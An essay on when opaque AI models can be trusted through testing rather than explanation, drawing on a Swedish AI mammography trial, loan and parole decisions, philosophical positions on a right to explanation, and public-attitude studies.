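A Swedish trial of breast screening shows how much testing can establish about a model that nobody explains. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software, a neural network called Transpara, sent high-risk images to two radiologists and the rest to one. It also highlighted suspicious findings, according to RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners. The highlights showed radiologists where to look but didn't explain what the network had found there.

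The main results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates are from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
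| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

The second row makes this a much better test than a comparison on stored images. A woman whose cancer the screening missed will often notice symptoms before her next appointment, whichever method the clinic used, so doctors can count many of the misses. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and about 82 more appeared later, so it found 80.5% of the total.

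The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if it did not raise the rate of these later cancers by 20% or more. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces later cancers. The trial did show that screening with AI finds a larger share of cancers without more false alarms.

Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured either deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Such cancers would count as successes in the table. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* reports that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. A clinic with inexperienced radiologists can't assume it would get the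 same results, and the trial can't show whether the software works equally well for every ethnic group.

A trial also tests one version of a program, in this case version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian images. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The update also changes which images get a second radiologist, and the trial did not test the newer version. The trial's main results appeared almost five years after the first women enrolled, so regulators who rely on testing have to decide which updates need a new trial.

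Screening in the AI group used both the risk scores and the highlights, so the trial can't show whether the highlights helped. But the researchers could establish that screening worked at least as well as before without knowing why the network gave any particular image a high score.

### Decisions whose mistakes stay hidden

Testing works less well when a decision prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. A lender never learns whether a customer it refused would have repaid. Similarly, a prisoner denied parole because the board wrongly considers him dangerous cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. The board discovers a mistake only when someone it released commits another crime.

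A harsher system can look more accurate because reoffending is recorded only for prisoners who are released. Suppose a board uses a score to release 2,000 of 3,000 prisoners, and 400 of them reoffend, a rate of 20%. It then tightens the limit and refuses another 500, of whom 175 would have reoffended. Now 225 of 1,500 released prisoners reoffend, and the rate falls to 15%. The published figures leave out the other 325 people refused under the tighter limit, who are in prison but would not have reoffended.

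A lender can measure how often it wrongly refuses people by approving some rejected applicants at random, but few parole boards could release prisoners they considered dangerous at random.

Cheon objects to relying on tests for a different reason. People can reasonably trust a pill if it is safe and effective and they know when to take it, even if nobody knows how it works. But they also expect a decision about their character or abilities to be fair and to take account of their interests. A parole score could be right as often as any other method and still rest on something that should not count against a prisoner.

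Babic and colleagues make a similar distinction within medicine. They accept a black box that detects irregular heartbeats, because accuracy matters most there. But if a program decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, they prefer an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is less accurate. Unlike a diagnosis, a dialysis place given to one patient is unavailable to another. Rudin, who is usually presented as their opponent, would also choose the interpretable model in such cases.

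### Reasons that help people act

Suppose a lender had a perfect model that refused only people who would default. A refused customer who wanted to buy a house in three years would still need to know whether to pay off her debts or look for a better-paid job, and she could not learn that from any evidence about the model's accuracy.

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to explanation on people's important interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their case to those who decide about them and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. This interest matters most in institutions where others have power over people who can't realistically leave. She argues that to protect it, people need to know which rules applied to them, what justifies those rules and what caused the decision. She considers the burden of providing this information tolerable.

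Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for similar reasons. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and find out what to change to get a different outcome. A post-hoc explanation can help with all three to some extent, provided it is true.

Cheon argues that an explanation may be necessary for judging a decision even if it is not sufficient. This is a reply to Scott Robbins, who considers a loan applicant who is told that her debts are too high for her income. She doesn't know enough about lending to tell whether that is a good reason to refuse her, so Robbins would give explanations to the loan officer instead. But she can take the explanation to an adviser who does know about lending, which she couldn't do if the lender told her nothing.

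Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral grounds to want are hard, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also reject a general right to explanation, which they think is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

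Taylor's objection is strongest against the part of Vredenburgh's right that concerns justification. A lender can rerun its model to find out whether a smaller debt would have changed the result, but the lender itself has to explain why debt should matter, because no experiment on the model will show that. Taylor's alternative depends on knowing the outcomes, and the most important outcomes are unknown for refused borrowers and prisoners.

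### A justification under the rules

Górski thinks that the search for better descriptions of models has confused describing how somebody arrived at a conclusion with giving reasons to accept it, two tasks that philosophers of science distinguish. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but has to defend it with experiments. Similarly, a judge has to state the facts and the law and show how they lead to the ruling, but nobody expects her to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing.

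Górski thinks most explanation software describes only how a model reached its output, in terms that suit its developers, while a borrower who is refused a loan needs a justification. He compares a bank that buys a credit score with a Polish court that consults an expert. The court usually follows the expert's opinion, but it doesn't have to, and it can't justify its ruling just by saying that the expert decided.

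Suppose a customer earns £2,000 a month and the lender's published rule is that loan repayments may take up at most 35% of income, or £700. The new loan would bring her repayments to £780. If a letter gives her these figures, she can show that one of her debts is already paid, or argue that the rule does not cover student loans or that a 35% limit is unreasonable. A Shapley value of +16 points for debt would not give her these grounds for dispute. *Data over dialogue* (2025) finds a related problem in medicine, where the focus on explanation has led researchers to neglect justification.

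The lender could justify a decision with a reason that played no part in it. If its black box rejected a customer's application because of an obscure combination of facts, an employee could search the rulebook for a rule she happened to break. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal because it would threaten his own role, but says there is no money for it. Lack of money may be a good reason, but he would still reject the proposal if his staff raised the money, so they would waste their time. Likewise, if the lender cited the customer's debt, she could pay it off and be refused again.

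Górski suggests that language models could write justifications with support from a layer of expert rules, but warns that the models can present false information as fact.

A lender can check a justification, like any other explanation, by running the model again with the stated problem removed. The lender also has to let the decision depend on the reasons it gives. An appeal court can overturn a ruling if the judge's stated reasons do not support it, whatever she was privately thinking. If a lender finds a new reason each time a customer disproves the last one, its reasons only appear to justify the decision.

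With these two conditions, Górski's proposal requires both a faithful explanation and a justification. The proposal is therefore more demanding than a requirement to describe the model, and it is much easier to meet with a model whose own rules are the lender's rules.

### Are people any easier to explain?

The comparison with judges invites the broader objection that people often don't know why they decided as they did, and that the reasons they give may be ones they thought of afterwards. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence of this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human ones are. Hatherley and colleagues also compare AI with humans to defend post-hoc explanations, arguing that patients rely on doctors' explanations that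 may not match how the doctors reached their diagnoses.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Someone who accepts the first premise can easily doubt the second, since a customer who is refused a loan could object to opaque decisions by both loan officers and models.

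The comparison between AI and human experts holds best for a single expert judgement. A radiologist who says that a shadow "looks wrong" may be unable to explain further, so her hospital has to rely on her record. If the hospital accepts this from her, it can hardly reject an equally well-tested program just because the program provides no explanation either.

It holds less well when one model replaces many people. Suppose loan officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good customers, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will refuse only one good customer in 1,000. If the banks instead buy the same model, with the same error rate, it will refuse the same 10% of good customers at every bank. Real loan officers share some prejudices, so the true difference is smaller, but a customer with an unusual file still has more chances with three people than with three copies of one program.

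Challenging a person's decision also differs from challenging a model's. A loan officer can listen to a customer, realize that he misunderstood her file and change his mind, whereas a model's output changes only if somebody alters the inputs or the model. But a loan officer asked whether he would have approved the same application from a man can only guess, and may flatter himself. With a model, the lender can change that one fact and see whether the output changes. People have reason to expect more of models than of loan officers because a reliable answer is available, often with little effort.

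Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in certain situations. The opacity of human reasoning is therefore a good reason not to demand that a model account for every step of its calculation, but it hardly justifies withholding answers that the lender could easily get.

### What the public prefers

Some of the public demand for explanations may rest on the mistake that Zerilli and colleagues describe. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

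The citizens' juries that the ICO helped to commission had more time to consider the matter. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes how two juries, each of 18 people, heard evidence for five days and then chose between more accurate systems and more easily explained ones. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys with patients, but gave explanations at least equal weight for recruitment and criminal justice. Some jurors wanted explanations so that people could learn how to improve their prospects, an argument close to Vredenburgh's, and so that humans could find and correct bias.

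Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants, published as *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Participants considered AI interpretability more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But those were also the conditions in which they put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two.

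The jurors wanted the more accurate system for allocating kidneys, and Nussberger's participants put accuracy first when there was not enough for everyone. If public opinion should guide the decision, both results count against Babic and colleagues' view of dialysis. People may think that wasting a scarce kidney is worse than being unable to explain who received it.

However, these studies asked people to choose between accuracy and explanations. The evidence suggests that organisations rarely have to sacrifice much accuracy to explain decisions about loans or predictions of reoffending, so a preference for accuracy doesn't show that people would accept a black box in those cases. The participants were also mostly imagining decisions about others. Someone who has just been denied parole may care more about the reasons, and the board may still owe them an explanation even if most people would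 do without one.

### A cancer screen, a loan and a parole score

The table applies the four positions to three decisions. Not all their supporters have written about every case, so some entries extend their arguments.

| Position | Cancer screen | Loan | Parole score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin: use interpretable models | Try to build one, and use a black box only if it is clearly better | Points score or additive model | Short list of rules |
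| Babic, Ghassemi and London: test first | Randomised trial of the version in use | Error rates for each group, and a sample of risky approvals | Tests miss wrongful refusals, so use fixed, readable rules |
| Vredenburgh and Wachter: give people reasons | Tell the woman what happens next and why | The data, the rules and the changes that would reverse a refusal | The same, early enough to prepare for the hearing |
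| Górski: justify the decision | Evidence that screening with the program works | The customer's finances set against the lending rules | The board's own reasons under parole law, with the score as one expert opinion |

Post-hoc explanations matter least for the cancer screen. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious will have further examinations that usually show whether she has cancer, so knowing why the network gave her image a high score would add little. Rudin would still want researchers to try for an interpretable model, but she does not rule out a black box if they fail. Explanations would matter more if a hospital used the same score to decide which patients had to wait for treatment, because a patient at the back of the queue could reasonably ask why she was there.

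For the loan, all four positions favour an interpretable model, as long as it predicts repayment about as well as the black box. The lender can test the model, read its reasons directly and compare them with the lending rules. The positions differ if the black box predicts clearly better. Rudin would ask whether it would still do so after better data and a more serious attempt at an interpretable model. Babic and colleagues could accept the black box if testing supported it, while Vredenburgh and Górski would accept it only if the lender could still give the customer true reasons that she could act on. Counterfactuals checked against the model might be enough for Vredenburgh, but Górski would also want to know which lending rule the customer had failed to meet.

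Relying on a post-hoc explanation is hardest to justify for the parole score. The board can't observe most of its wrongful refusals, the prisoner can't apply to a different board, and a list of three rules predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. An auditor might still use Shapley values to look for faults in a complicated score. But a prisoner who receives only those values can't tell whether they describe the score correctly, and even if they do, he doesn't learn why the board thinks they justify keeping him in prison.
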